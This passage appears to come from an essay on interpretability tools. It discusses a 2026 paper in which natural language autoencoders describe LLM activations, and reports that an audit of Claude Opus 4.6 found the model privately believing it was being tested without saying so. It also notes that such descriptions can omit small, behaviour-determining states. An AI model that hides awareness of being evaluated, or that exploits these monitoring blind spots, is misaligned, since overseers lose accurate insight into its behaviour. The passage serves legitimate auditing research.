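The new methods also select which explanation to give, sometimes by a rule that nobody chose for that purpose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another model's internal state in words, and a third to reconstruct the state from the description. They train the two together and count a description as good if the reconstruction is close to the original state. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

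The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the whole state, which may not be what an auditor cares about. A suspicion that affects only a small part of the state but determines how the model behaves might add so little to the reconstruction that the description leaves it out. The training also does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful to the model, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.
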